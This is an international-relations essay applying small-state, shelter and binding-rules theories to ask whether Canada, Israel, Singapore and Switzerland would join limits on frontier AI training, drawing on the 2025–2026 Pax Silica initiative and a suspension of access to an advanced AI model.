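# Small-state theory and AI governance: would Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland join limits on frontier AI early, or broker between the blocs?

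## What is a small state, and do these four countries qualify?

Small-state theory is the branch of international relations research that explains how countries too weak to set the terms of world politics protect themselves and get some of what they want. Its first comprehensive work, Annette Baker Fox's *The Power of Small States* (1959), dealt with diplomacy in the Second World War, and for years afterwards scholars focused mainly on whether small countries could survive. Later research turned to trade, international organisations and influence. The theory covers many countries, since more than half the members of the United Nations have populations under ten million (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, *Small State Foreign Policy*, 2017).

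Artificial intelligence is a new case for small-state theory. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and other countries live with the results. Governments may one day agree to a restraint regime, under which states would limit the development of frontier AI and accept checks on compliance. Other countries would then have to decide whether to join early, wait, or try to bring the United States and China together. Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are useful to compare because all four are rich and technically capable, but Canada and Israel rely on the United States for their security, while Singapore and Switzerland have no great-power ally. Whether the theory applies to them depends on what "small" means, which scholars have debated for half a century.

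### Size, relationships and beliefs

The simplest way to define a small state is by population. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore founded in 1992, admits countries with fewer than ten million inhabitants, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020). It had 108 members in 2020, and the ministry gave the same number in *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026). *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (Long, 2022) notes that the World Bank and the Commonwealth both use a much lower limit of 1.5 million, with exceptions. The World Bank's group, for example, includes Jamaica, which has 2.9 million people. Among academics, David Vital proposed limits of ten million for developed countries and twenty million for developing ones. Most definitions since then stop at ten or fifteen million,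 though Thorhallsson and Steinsson find a few that go up to thirty million.

A population ceiling is clear and easy to apply, but it is always arbitrary, because one more resident can move a country into a different category. Population is also only a rough guide to power. Thorhallsson has suggested using six kinds of size instead: population and territory; control over the country's own affairs and borders; military and administrative capacity; the economy; how people inside and outside the country see it; and the ambitions of its elites. This is more realistic, but a country can easily be small on three of the six and large on the others.

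Clive Archer, Alyson Bailes and Anders Wivel instead defined a small state as the weaker part in an asymmetric relationship, and Long builds on them. New Zealand, for example, is small relative to the United States but very large relative to a Pacific island. Long had gone further in an earlier article, *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship* (2017), urging scholars to drop "small state" as a category. His example was Mexico, which had 113 million people and the world's eleventh-largest economy. Calling it small made little sense, yet its relationship with the United States was plainly unequal. A state may also be far weaker than another militarily but much less so in trade or diplomacy.

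The relational approach is useful in practice because it draws attention to the conditions under which the weaker side gets its way. Long names three: how far the small state's wishes are from the great power's existing policy, how much the great power's policymakers care about the issue, and whether they agree among themselves. A small state has the most room when the gap is narrow or the issue is too obscure for senior policymakers to care about. Frontier AI is a prominent issue in both Washington and Beijing, which makes either government harder to influence.

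The definition is so broad that it covers almost every country. Even Germany and Japan are weaker parties relative to the United States. Long accepts that his approach does not sort countries into fixed classes, and replies that researchers can compare relationships instead. That works well enough for studying influence, but it is less useful for judging whether a finding about Iceland should hold for Canada.

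Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, offered a third test in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), a review essay named after the tiny people of *Gulliver's Travels*. Keohane asked what a country's leaders believe they can do to the international system, and divided states into four classes:

- System-determining states have leaders who think they can shape the system by acting alone. These are the great powers.
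- System-influencing states cannot dominate the system, but their leaders expect to sway it, alone or with others.
- System-affecting states make little difference alone. Their leaders think they can have an effect by working in small groups or through international organisations. Keohane equated this class with middle powers.
- System-ineffectual states have leaders who expect no real effect either alone or in a small group, so that foreign policy becomes a matter of adjusting to what others do. These are the small powers.

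Keohane's test explains behaviour better than population size does, since a government that thinks it can change nothing will not spend much effort trying. But leaders can overestimate or underestimate their own influence. Long also objects to the usual picture of the bottom class as countries with purely local concerns. Rising seas threaten the existence of some island states, and several small countries are heavily involved in global finance, so these countries pursue worldwide interests.

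### Applying the definitions

The table applies all three tests to the four countries. Population and GDP are rounded figures for the mid-2020s. The Keohane classes for Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are judgements, and a reasonable person could move any of them by one class.

| | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 41 million | About 10 million | About 6 million | About 9 million |
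| GDP (US dollars) | About 2.3 trillion | About 0.6 trillion | About 0.6 trillion | About 1 trillion |
| Alliance status | NATO member; shares continental air defence with the US | No mutual-defence treaty; US military aid and "major non-NATO ally" status | No treaty with a great power; close defence ties with the US | Permanently neutral; no alliance |
| AI research standing | Early centre of deep learning; Cohere trains its own models, below the frontier | Strong in start-ups and chip design; no frontier developer | High in international rankings; data-centre hub; no frontier developer | Strong in fundamental research; one of the world's most powerful supercomputers; no frontier developer |
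| Under ten million people? | No | On the line | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker party on frontier AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keohane's class | System-affecting | System-affecting, largely through Washington | Between system-affecting and system-ineffectual | Between system-affecting and system-ineffectual |

Canada has too many people to count as a small state under any population test in the literature. It belongs to the G7, the club of large advanced economies, and the Network for Strategic Analysis (2020), a Canadian research network, puts it in Keohane's system-affecting class. The network was writing about autonomous weapons, and meant influence gained by promoting norms and working with others. Canada is small only under the relational definition, because the United States is its main ally and by far its largest customer, and Canada cannot change the terms of that relationship alone.

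Israel is harder to place. Its population is almost exactly at the Forum's ceiling, which shows why a population ceiling is a poor test. Its military power is far beyond what ten million people would normally support, and most outside experts believe that it has nuclear weapons, which its government neither confirms nor denies. One typology that Long describes, by Neal Jesse and John Dreyer, reserves "small state" for countries that are weak both globally and within their region, which excludes Israel because it is strong in its region. But Israel is the weaker party in its relationship with the United States, and relies on it for weapons, money and diplomatic cover. Thorhallsson and Steinsson list access to an ally's resources, technology and intelligence among the main things that small states get from alliances, and Israel gets a great deal of all three.

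Singapore and Switzerland are clearly small by population, and both have chosen the label. With Costa Rica, Jordan and Liechtenstein, they formed the "Small Five", a group that called for reform of the UN Security Council. On Keohane's test, this counts against them, because they evidently thought a small group could have some effect, and that belief is the mark of a middle power. Singapore's reputation also counts against classing it as a small state. Long reports that when he asks graduate students to name rising powers, a couple of them propose Singapore almost every year, alongside China, India and Brazil.

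The differences between these countries are smaller when it comes to frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the position shared by countries without a frontier developer, which have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. Canada is in this position despite its membership of the G7, as is Israel despite the strength of its air force.

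The four countries still have some leverage. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States*, a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that small states gain bargaining power by making themselves hard to do without. Switzerland has the Alps supercomputer and strong universities in Zurich and Lausanne. Singapore has two national supercomputers and has committed more than S$1 billion of public money to its AI strategy. These assets make both countries harder to bully, but they do not let either one decide what American and Chinese developers train next.

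The relational definition is therefore the useful one for AI, and all four countries qualify under it. The other two definitions still matter for the predictions, because Canada, with 41 million people and a seat in the G7, has options that Singapore lacks, and a government that believes in small groups of countries will behave differently from one that does not.

### Middle powers

Canada is harder to classify because a separate body of theory treats it as a "middle power", a term that is largely a Canadian invention. As the Second World War ended, Canada and Australia wanted a say in the peace, and Canadian officials put the term forward during the negotiations that created the United Nations. Their bid for representation on the Security Council failed, but the term remained in use, as Robertson and Carr recount in *Is anyone a middle power?* (2023). Scholars have since defined middle powers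 in four ways: by their contribution to international order, by rank, by conduct, and by what they call themselves. Defining them by rank has worked badly, because Canada and Australia usually come between eighth and fifteenth in lists of economic or military weight, far from the middle of 195 states, and scholars leave out similarly placed countries such as Russia and Iran.

Robertson and Carr find that all four definitions assume middle powers take an interest in the whole world, work through multilateral bodies, and behave as good citizens who improve the international order. Applied to AI, these assumptions suggest that a middle power would help start a restraint regime, recruit other members and carry some of the burden because it sees this as its role. Small-state theory instead predicts that a state would look first at what the regime does for its own safety and prosperity, and at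 what its protector thinks.

The two theories are hard to tell apart when countries agree, since small states also favour multilateral organisations. Their predictions differ more when the United States objects, but even then the prediction from middle-power theory is unclear. The theory developed around countries that supported an American-led order, so it offers little guidance on how a good international citizen acts when the United States opposes the cause. If a Canadian government pressed ahead with limits over American opposition, that would be strong evidence for the idea of a middle-power role. Signing a popular declaration alongside Washington would be evidence for neither theory.

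Robertson and Carr examined Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico over two decades and concluded that the concept of a "middle power" no longer helps to distinguish or interpret these states. They deliberately included Canada as a hard case for their argument, because the theory should work there if it works anywhere. They advise scholars to stop using the term.

Writers on AI have given "middle power" new meanings. Some use it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues apply it to places that host no frontier developer but influence how people buy, use and regulate frontier models. Both uses depend more on a country's position relative to the United States and China than on its conduct, so they are close to the relational definition of a small state.

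### What a restraint regime would require

As of December 2026, no binding agreement limits the development of frontier AI, so what one would require of a country like Switzerland has to be inferred from how a limit could work. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and these chips and buildings are easier to find and count than ideas.

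The central obligation would be to allow no large training runs on national territory, and negotiators would have to define "large". Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. This promise would restrict the four countries little at first, since no company based in any of them is known to have crossed that threshold. Canada comes closest. Its company Cohere trains and releases general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below the threshold. Over time, the promise would restrict members more, because they would have given up the option of catching up, and the threshold would have to fall as training methods improve to keep the same capabilities out of reach. It could eventually cover a company like Cohere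 or a university supercomputer.

A ban on training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. Members would probably have to register large holdings of chips, license big data centres, and stop chips from reaching countries outside the agreement. This work would be greatest for Singapore, where RSIS counts more than 70 data centres. Google has committed over US$850 million to the country, Amazon's cloud business is investing a further S$12 billion by 2028, and Alibaba and Huawei are also present. Singapore's officials would be policing equipment that belongs to American and Chinese companies, whether or not the United States and China had joined.

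Outside inspectors would need to enter data centres and see enough of the records to tell whether someone had used the chips for a forbidden run. Companies would worry about trade secrets, and governments would worry about their own computing, which differs a good deal among the four countries. A public research machine such as Alps should be fairly easy to open to visitors, but Israel's military and intelligence systems would not be. Singapore would have a milder version of this problem because a branch of its armed forces is devoted to digital and intelligence work.

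Members would also have to restrict their researchers and firms, because both can move. A company barred from a large training run at home could pay for one abroad, and a university group could publish a method that cuts the cost of training tenfold, weakening the threshold for everyone. Laws against paying for runs abroad would be of a familiar kind, but rules against sharing such methods would restrict scientific publication. They would meet fierce resistance in Canada and Switzerland, where university research is much of the country's strength in AI. Limits that cover only frontier training need not affect ordinary uses of AI, such as the drug discovery and medical imaging in which Swiss firms specialise.

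Most countries in this position would have to build the legal machinery nearly from scratch. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body they found lacks the power to act on its own results. They accept that a country without a frontier developer cannot on its own write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but think such countries could more realistically help build the operational machinery around those treaties. Anton Leicht, a critic they discuss, is more pessimistic. Leicht thinks international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic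 necessity.

Small states have mostly not been asking for restraint on AI. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) with Rwanda. It groups the difficulties that members of the Forum reported into four areas: money and other resources, small home markets, data, and skilled people. The governments did ask for guidance on safety, but the difficulties they listed are those of countries that want more AI. An AI developer quoted by RSIS expressed the underlying fear by asking, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Such governments would see limits that made their access to AI less certain as a further risk, even if those limits made the world safer.

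Small-state theory does not give a single answer to what these four countries would do. Thorhallsson and Steinsson say scholars agree that small states generally prefer multilateralism, but that no conclusion about security policy applies to all of them. Frontier AI is as much a security question as a regulatory one, so several competing accounts of small-state behaviour could apply. A sheltering state accepts the lead of a stronger state or an organisation in return for protection, and would join when its protector did. A state seeking binding rules wants law to restrain countries it cannot restrain itself, and would push for a treaty and sign early. A free-riding state enjoys the safety that other countries' restraint produces, and would stay out or sign up to as little as possible. A hedging state keeps up ties with both great powers, and would put off any commitment that forced it to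 choose between them. A brokering state gains influence by connecting parties that will not deal with each other directly, and might hold back from joining so that both sides would keep trusting it.

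## Why do small states seek shelter, and what would shelter mean in AI?

Of these accounts, shelter theory applies most obviously to Canada and Israel, because they rely on the United States. Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, developed the theory with several colleagues to explain why small countries attach themselves to larger ones even when no enemy threatens them. In a 2016 article, Alyson Bailes, Bradley Thayer and Thorhallsson argued that standard alliance theory, built mostly around great powers, misses much of what small countries want from an ally.

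### What counts as shelter

Small countries have weaknesses that good government alone cannot remove, according to Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*. They divide the help that such countries look for into three kinds:

- Political shelter is military protection and diplomatic backing, along with international rules that make bullying costly. A small country cannot field a large army, has little territory to retreat into, and may lack the officials even to study a foreign policy question properly.
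- Economic shelter includes loans, investment, a shared currency and access to a bigger market. Small economies depend on trade and on a handful of industries, so a fall in one export price can hurt the whole country.
- Societal shelter is a steady inflow of people and ideas. Small countries cannot train every kind of specialist at home, and they stagnate if their students and scientists lose touch with larger societies.

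Thorhallsson and Steinsson expect shelter to make a crisis less likely, bring assistance while it lasts, and support the recovery. In a bank run, for example, membership of a large currency union may stop depositors from panicking. If they panic anyway, a big central bank can lend to the banks that same day, and cheap loans and open export markets later help the country recover. A country can have good shelter at one of these stages and none at another.

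A provider of shelter may attach conditions, interfere in domestic politics, or expect support for policies that embarrass the smaller country. Membership of international organisations also takes up officials' time, which is scarce in small governments. Thorhallsson and Steinsson call a relationship shelter only if its benefits to the small state outweigh these drawbacks, and they note that small states have often left or renegotiated arrangements that were no longer worthwhile.

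### Why domestic needs matter

Realists, who see world politics mainly as a competition for power, usually say a small state can either side with the strongest state (bandwagoning) or join a coalition against it (balancing). Both are responses to power outside the small state's borders. In *Do Small States Need ‘Alliance Shelter’?*, Thorhallsson and Bailes (2017) accept that military weakness matters but add economic and social needs at home. On their account, a government may align with a partner because it needs a stable currency or places for its students to study.

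A small state need not choose a single side, because different providers of shelter can meet different needs. Thorhallsson and Bailes found that Denmark, Norway and Iceland got military protection from NATO and the United States, while all five Nordic countries gained markets through European integration and looked mainly to each other for societal shelter. An international organisation can also provide shelter, even without an army. Thorhallsson and Steinsson think small states gain disproportionately from such organisations, because common rules restrain large members more than small ones.

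The timing of some decisions supports the emphasis on domestic needs. Sweden and Finland joined the European Union in 1995, soon after severe economic crises and just after the Soviet threat ended. Iceland applied in 2009, after its banks failed, and froze the application in 2013 as its economy recovered. Neither balancing nor bandwagoning explains this timing well. The Finnish case is less clear because Thorhallsson and Bailes say Finland also wanted to secure its place in the West, which is partly a security motive.

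### Iceland's shelters and what they cost

The theory grew out of the case of Iceland, which has no armed forces and had about 330,000 people when Thorhallsson and Bailes wrote. Iceland was a founding member of NATO in 1949. In 1951, after the Korean War broke out, it let the United States station forces on the island. Its leaders doubted that NATO membership alone would deter a Soviet attack or a socialist coup at home.

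The United States gave Iceland economic help as well as military protection. Iceland received more Marshall aid per person than any other country, and the American base at Keflavik brought in jobs and foreign currency. The base also gave Iceland leverage in its fishing disputes with Britain between the 1950s and the 1970s. Icelandic governments could threaten to close the base or leave NATO, which gave Washington a reason to press Britain for a settlement. The drawbacks were mostly political, as the base and NATO membership divided Icelanders until the late 1970s.

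Iceland gave up less for Nordic shelter, which was mainly social and diplomatic. Icelanders can work, study and claim social security elsewhere in the region, and Nordic diplomats often take joint positions at the United Nations. But Nordic cooperation does not include a promise of mutual defence, and the 2011 Nordic declaration of solidarity explicitly excluded armed attack.

Iceland got access to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area, which it joined in 1994. In return, it has to adopt most single-market rules without a vote. It stayed outside the EU, partly to keep control of its fisheries, so it never got the euro or the backing of the European Central Bank. Its banks could expand across Europe, but only Iceland's small central bank backed them.

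American protection weakened in 2006. Washington announced in March that it would withdraw its fighter jets and helicopters, although Iceland's government wanted them to stay, and the base closed in September. The 1951 agreement stayed in force and other NATO members later took turns patrolling Icelandic airspace, so Iceland kept some of its political shelter. But it learned that the arrangement had depended on American interest in the North Atlantic, which had declined with the end of the Cold War.

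The financial crisis was a harder test. Iceland's three largest banks failed within about a week in October 2008. The US Federal Reserve had just opened emergency currency lines to Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but it turned Iceland down. Britain, a NATO ally, used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of one of the banks. Iceland eventually received about $2.1 billion from the International Monetary Fund and $2.5 billion from the Nordic countries, but Britain and the Netherlands held up some of the money while they pressed Iceland to compensate their savers. In terms of the theory, Iceland had some help recovering from the shock but almost none absorbing it.

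Thorhallsson and Steinsson contrast this with Ireland, which belonged to the EU and the euro and got help faster. That is right about lending to the banks, which the European Central Bank provided from the start, but less convincing for the crisis as a whole. Ireland's formal rescue programme came two years after Iceland's. Ireland had better shelter during the crisis but paid a good deal for it afterwards, because European officials pushed its government to repay its banks' senior bondholders in full. Iceland let its banks default on most of their foreign creditors.

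### Entrapment and abandonment

Iceland's experience in 2006 is an example of what alliance scholars call abandonment, when an ally fails to provide expected help. The opposite danger is entrapment, when an ally drags a country into a dispute the country would rather avoid. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A government that fears abandonment can show more loyalty, but that makes it harder to stay out of its ally's quarrels. If it keeps its distance, its ally has less reason to help.

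The weaker ally usually fares worse in this trade-off because it needs the alliance more. Iceland's government publicly supported the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and critics at home suspected it of trying to keep the American jets at Keflavik. If so, it accepted some entrapment to keep them there. The United States left three years later anyway.

An agreement to limit frontier AI could create either danger. A country that joined over American objections would risk losing American protection or technology. One that declined to join out of loyalty to the United States could end up enforcing American technology controls against China, and facing Chinese retaliation, in a competition whose pace it could not influence.

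### How well does the theory travel?

Shelter theory may fit only very small states. Iceland has no army and a tiny diplomatic service, whereas Israel has a powerful military and Canada a large foreign ministry. Thorhallsson and Bailes apply the framework to countries as large as Sweden, with nearly ten million people, but their own survey shows that larger countries manage with less shelter. Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, and Norwegian voters refused EU membership in 1994. Sweden and Finland joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but balancing against Russia explains that decision just as well as seeking shelter does.

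A more serious problem is that almost any foreign tie can count as shelter. The framework covers alliances, trade, loans, study abroad and even international norms. If Norway is sheltering when it joins NATO, and so is Sweden when it stays neutral under informal Western cover, it is hard to imagine a country that is not. Thorhallsson and Steinsson answer that a tie counts as shelter only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but outsiders often cannot judge this until years later. Their claim that a small state's prosperity depends on the nature and depth of its shelter is easier to check.

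The evidence for that claim is mixed. Norway and Iceland had nearly the same shelters in 2008, since both belonged to NATO, the European Economic Area and the Nordic institutions, and neither had the euro. Thorhallsson and Bailes report that Norway hardly wavered in the crisis, while Iceland's attempt to diversify into banking failed badly. The difference was domestic, since Norway had oil wealth and Iceland had oversized banks. Supporters of the theory can plausibly reply that a rich country needs less shelter, but that means wealth and sensible regulation can sometimes replace a protector.

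The Nordic comparison partly answers the charge that the theory rests on one case, Iceland. Thorhallsson and Bailes also apply the theory to Scotland, but Scotland is not independent, so this only illustrates it. Still, the theory's basic mechanism does not depend on Iceland. If a country cannot supply something important for itself, and one or two foreign providers control it, those providers will influence its foreign policy. In AI, the term "shelter" makes sense only where someone can name the provider, the benefit and what the state gives up in return.

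### Shelter in AI

By that stricter standard, frontier AI creates a need for shelter even in countries that are otherwise well defended. The table gives examples of what a provider could offer. Some already exist, and others are extensions of the theory.

| | Before a crisis | During a crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political shelter | Early access to restricted models, so that defenders can find and repair software flaws | Intelligence and cyber specialists from an ally | Diplomatic pressure on the attacker |
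| Economic shelter | Dependable supplies of chips and cloud computing | A place near the front of the queue when supplies run short | Investment and market access for damaged industries |
| Societal shelter | Research exchanges and training for local specialists | Foreign experts who already know the local systems | Joint laboratories that keep researchers from leaving |

Access to restricted models may be the most valuable part of shelter in AI. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find security flaws, so a government that gets access months late is exposed in the meantime. Military strength like Israel's does not remove this exposure. Models that anyone can download reduce the dependence somewhat, but the best of them lag behind the best closed ones.

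Shelter in AI is also easier to withdraw than most military protection. The United States took six months to leave Keflavik, and its treaty with Iceland survived, whereas a company can cut off a foreign user of its model within hours. Private firms own the models and data centres but operate under American law, so a small government may need good relations with both the company and Washington.

### What Pax Silica offers and asks

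The closest thing to a formal shelter arrangement for AI is Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) includes the initiative's founding declaration. The signers say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they list frontier models, chips, data centres, minerals and energy among the areas for partnership. In exchange, they agree on the importance of enforcing each other's protections for sensitive technology, screening investment, and resisting unfair trade practices. They do not mention China, though it is plainly the main concern.

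The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, *Straits Times*). It contains no promise to supply chips or models in an emergency, and it does not mention recovery. A signer therefore gets some reassurance about normal times but very little insurance against a shock, roughly Iceland's position before 2008.

At an event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, said Washington wants members to agree on which technologies are sensitive and which infrastructure is critical, so that none is surprised to find a foreign military in control of a partner's biggest port. He also mentioned talks on preferential market access, starting with minerals. In January 2026, he put the group's share of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity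 at roughly 76 percent. Exclusion from a group with that much capacity could harm a country. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that some observers call the group a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

The group grew quickly. Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, according to the technology news site MeriTalk, and the United Arab Emirates followed two days later. The trade publication GovConExec reported that Norway became the fifteenth signatory in May, after countries including India, Sweden, Finland and the Philippines. The European Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August.

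Singapore and Israel both signed at the first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, though accounts of Israel's accession conflict. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a briefing by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, lists Israel as attending without signing. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) dates Israel's accession to January, within 48 hours of Qatar's. But *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published the day after the summit by the Department of Industry in Australia, which also signed, lists Israel among the seven signers. Ng and Kertai do too, and the State Department called Israel an existing signatory when Qatar joined.

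The confusion probably comes from a separate agreement on AI research and critical technologies that the United States and Israel released on 16 January. In the text, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), the two governments call their new partnership a cornerstone of Pax Silica. Someone who read only the January news could easily have mistaken the agreement for Israel's entry.

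Canada and Switzerland appear to have stayed outside Pax Silica. Canada attended the first summit as an observer, according to BowerGroupAsia. Neither country is listed as a member in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), from the June summit. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after that summit, that the initiative has been criticized for leaving out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

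This pattern fits poorly with a simple version of shelter theory. Canada is a treaty ally of the United States but not a member, while Singapore was a founder without being a treaty ally. Membership seems to depend more on what a country contributes to the supply chain than on its alliances. Israel has chip designers, and Singapore has a port, a semiconductor industry and a lot of capital. Shelter theorists concentrate on what the small state needs, but the provider of shelter also chooses whom to admit.

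The expectations on member countries have become clearer over time. In June, 35 governments signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which aims to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". The statement is vague and non-binding, and a government could argue that limits on a few very large training runs are compatible with growth. But a signatory that joined a restraint regime against American wishes would have the statement cited against it. Helberg has also presented Pax Silica as shaping an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), so members may come under pressure to prefer American-led arrangements to global ones.

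In November, Israel and Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and seven other countries. Canada and Switzerland again did not sign. The declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Such cooperation could help a restraint regime if the United States ever supported one, because members would already have some practice in controlling where advanced chips go. Bean describes a related American project to track goods through ports, beginning in Panama, and suggests that its data could help enforce export controls on AI chips.

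The benefits are harder to find so far. Bean counts few tangible results and warns that partners will need to see clear gains. Singapore may fund the initiative as well as benefit from it, since its state investor Temasek is a prospective contributor to a Pax Silica fund. Israel is due to get a semiconductor plant, Fort Foundry One. It has also benefited diplomatically. At the June summit, American, Israeli and Emirati officials held what Helberg called their first trilateral economic dialogue, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

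### Asking for access to Mythos

The United States' promise to share the full range of AI technology with trusted partners guaranteed them little. Six months after signing up to it, the United States shut off two of the most advanced models and was not obliged to consult those partners. Anthropic, an American developer, disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export control directive, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). American officials had found weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

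Other governments raised the problem within days. G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, including Anthropic's, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Canada took part as a G7 member. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland do not belong to the G7, so Canada may have had a better route to this kind of shelter than the two founders of Pax Silica.

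Americans were the first to regain some access to Mythos. On 26 June, Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, first reported that Washington had allowed a limited release. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100. The general restriction did not last, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public. But the order in which access returned suggests that, when American officials are worried about a model, domestic users get it first and allies have to ask for it.

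The episode could push small states closer to Washington or away from it. The theory suggests that a country with no comparable alternative would move closer and try to qualify as a trusted partner. But a government could also conclude that American shelter is unreliable and seek shelter elsewhere, perhaps in a European arrangement or in a restraint regime that guaranteed its members access to safe models. Iceland did something similar when it applied to join the EU after the United States had let it down. Turning elsewhere is attractive only if the other provider has something to offer, and in 2026 no other ally could supply a model equal to the best American ones.

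### When a sheltered state would join

Shelter theory therefore predicts fairly definitely that a small state will join a restraint regime early if its main provider has joined, and will otherwise wait. If the United States were a member, a country like Israel could sign with little risk to its supply of weapons, chips and models, and might endanger that supply by refusing. It would still be an early joiner if China had not yet signed. If the United States were opposed, signing would put that whole supply at risk in return for limits that did not bind the leading developers.

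The prediction is strongest for Israel. It is also strong for Canada, which depends on American defence and trade despite its exclusion from Pax Silica, although Canada has more influence of its own and could seek shelter among other rich democracies. Singapore gets much of its technology from the United States but has no alliance to protect, so American opposition should be less certain to delay it. For Switzerland, the most relevant shelter provider would be the European Union, its largest market. If Canada or Israel signed a binding limit while Washington was actively opposing it, shelter theory would have failed in one of the cases where it should work best.

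## Do small states really prefer binding multilateral rules?

Shelter theory predicts that a small state will check with its protector before it signs anything. The binding-rules account predicts that it will want law that restrains the protector too. If that account is right, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland should all support limits on frontier AI and prefer a treaty to a declaration. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and size does not predict the four countries' treaty records very well.

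### Why rules should suit the weaker side

When two countries have a dispute and no rule covers it, the outcome depends largely on what each can threaten or offer. Small states can do little of either, and Thorhallsson and Steinsson note that they cannot afford the side payments that large states use to win others over. If the countries have already agreed on a rule, they can argue about whether one of them broke it. In the mid-1990s, for example, Costa Rica challenged an American limit on its underwear exports at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Costa Rica had almost nothing with which to threaten the United States, but it needed only to show that the limit broke WTO rules, and it won in 1997.

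Small states also have more weight in negotiating rules than their economies would give them. Singapore's vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as China's, and many treaty conferences work by consensus, so one small delegation can delay a text. How much weight small states have depends on the voting system. In most areas, a decision of the Council of the European Union now needs the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Thorhallsson and Steinsson point out that small members could block proposals more easily, at least on paper, when the Council decided by unanimity or simple majority.

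Rules make other countries easier to predict. A treaty can define cheating, set up a body to detect it and specify a penalty. Small states gain most from such a body because they have few embassies and spies. Switzerland could not easily find out what was running in a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, but if it joined a treaty limiting frontier AI, it might receive the same inspection reports as the United States.

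The hardest part of the argument is explaining why a great power would accept such limits and keep to them. Thorhallsson and Steinsson collect several answers. Governments want approval from other countries partly to persuade their own voters, and they value a reputation for legitimacy. Robert Keohane's work on international institutions adds reciprocity, meaning that a great power keeps its promises so that others will keep theirs.

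John Ikenberry, an American political scientist, gave a fuller answer in *After Victory* (2001), which studied the settlements after major wars. The winner of a war is briefly much stronger than everyone else, and weaker countries fear that it will either dominate or desert them. The winner can reassure them through institutional binding, which means tying itself to institutions in which they have a say. In return, they cooperate without constant coercion, and the winner gets an order that may outlast its lead. The standard examples are NATO and the economic institutions of the 1940s.

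Ikenberry's bargain is most attractive to a leading state that expects its advantage to fade. An American government that thought China was about to catch up in AI might want to lock in the rules while it was still ahead. One that expected its lead to grow would have much less reason to, and small states could offer little to change its mind.

### How binding is binding?

Political scientists place agreements on a range from soft to hard law using three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly the text commits the parties, precision is how clearly it specifies what they must do, and delegation is how much authority they give to a third party, such as a court or inspectorate. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation, while soft law is weaker on one or more. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, with inspectors to check it, would be hard law. A promise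 to "manage serious risks appropriately" would be soft even inside a treaty, because every government could decide for itself what was appropriate.

A small state should usually prefer hard law, because vague wording needs interpretation and the stronger party's interpretation tends to win. But soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty and leaves room to adjust when nobody knows how a problem will develop. These advantages are large in AI, because governments guard their independence most closely on national security and a precise computing threshold could be out of date within a few years.

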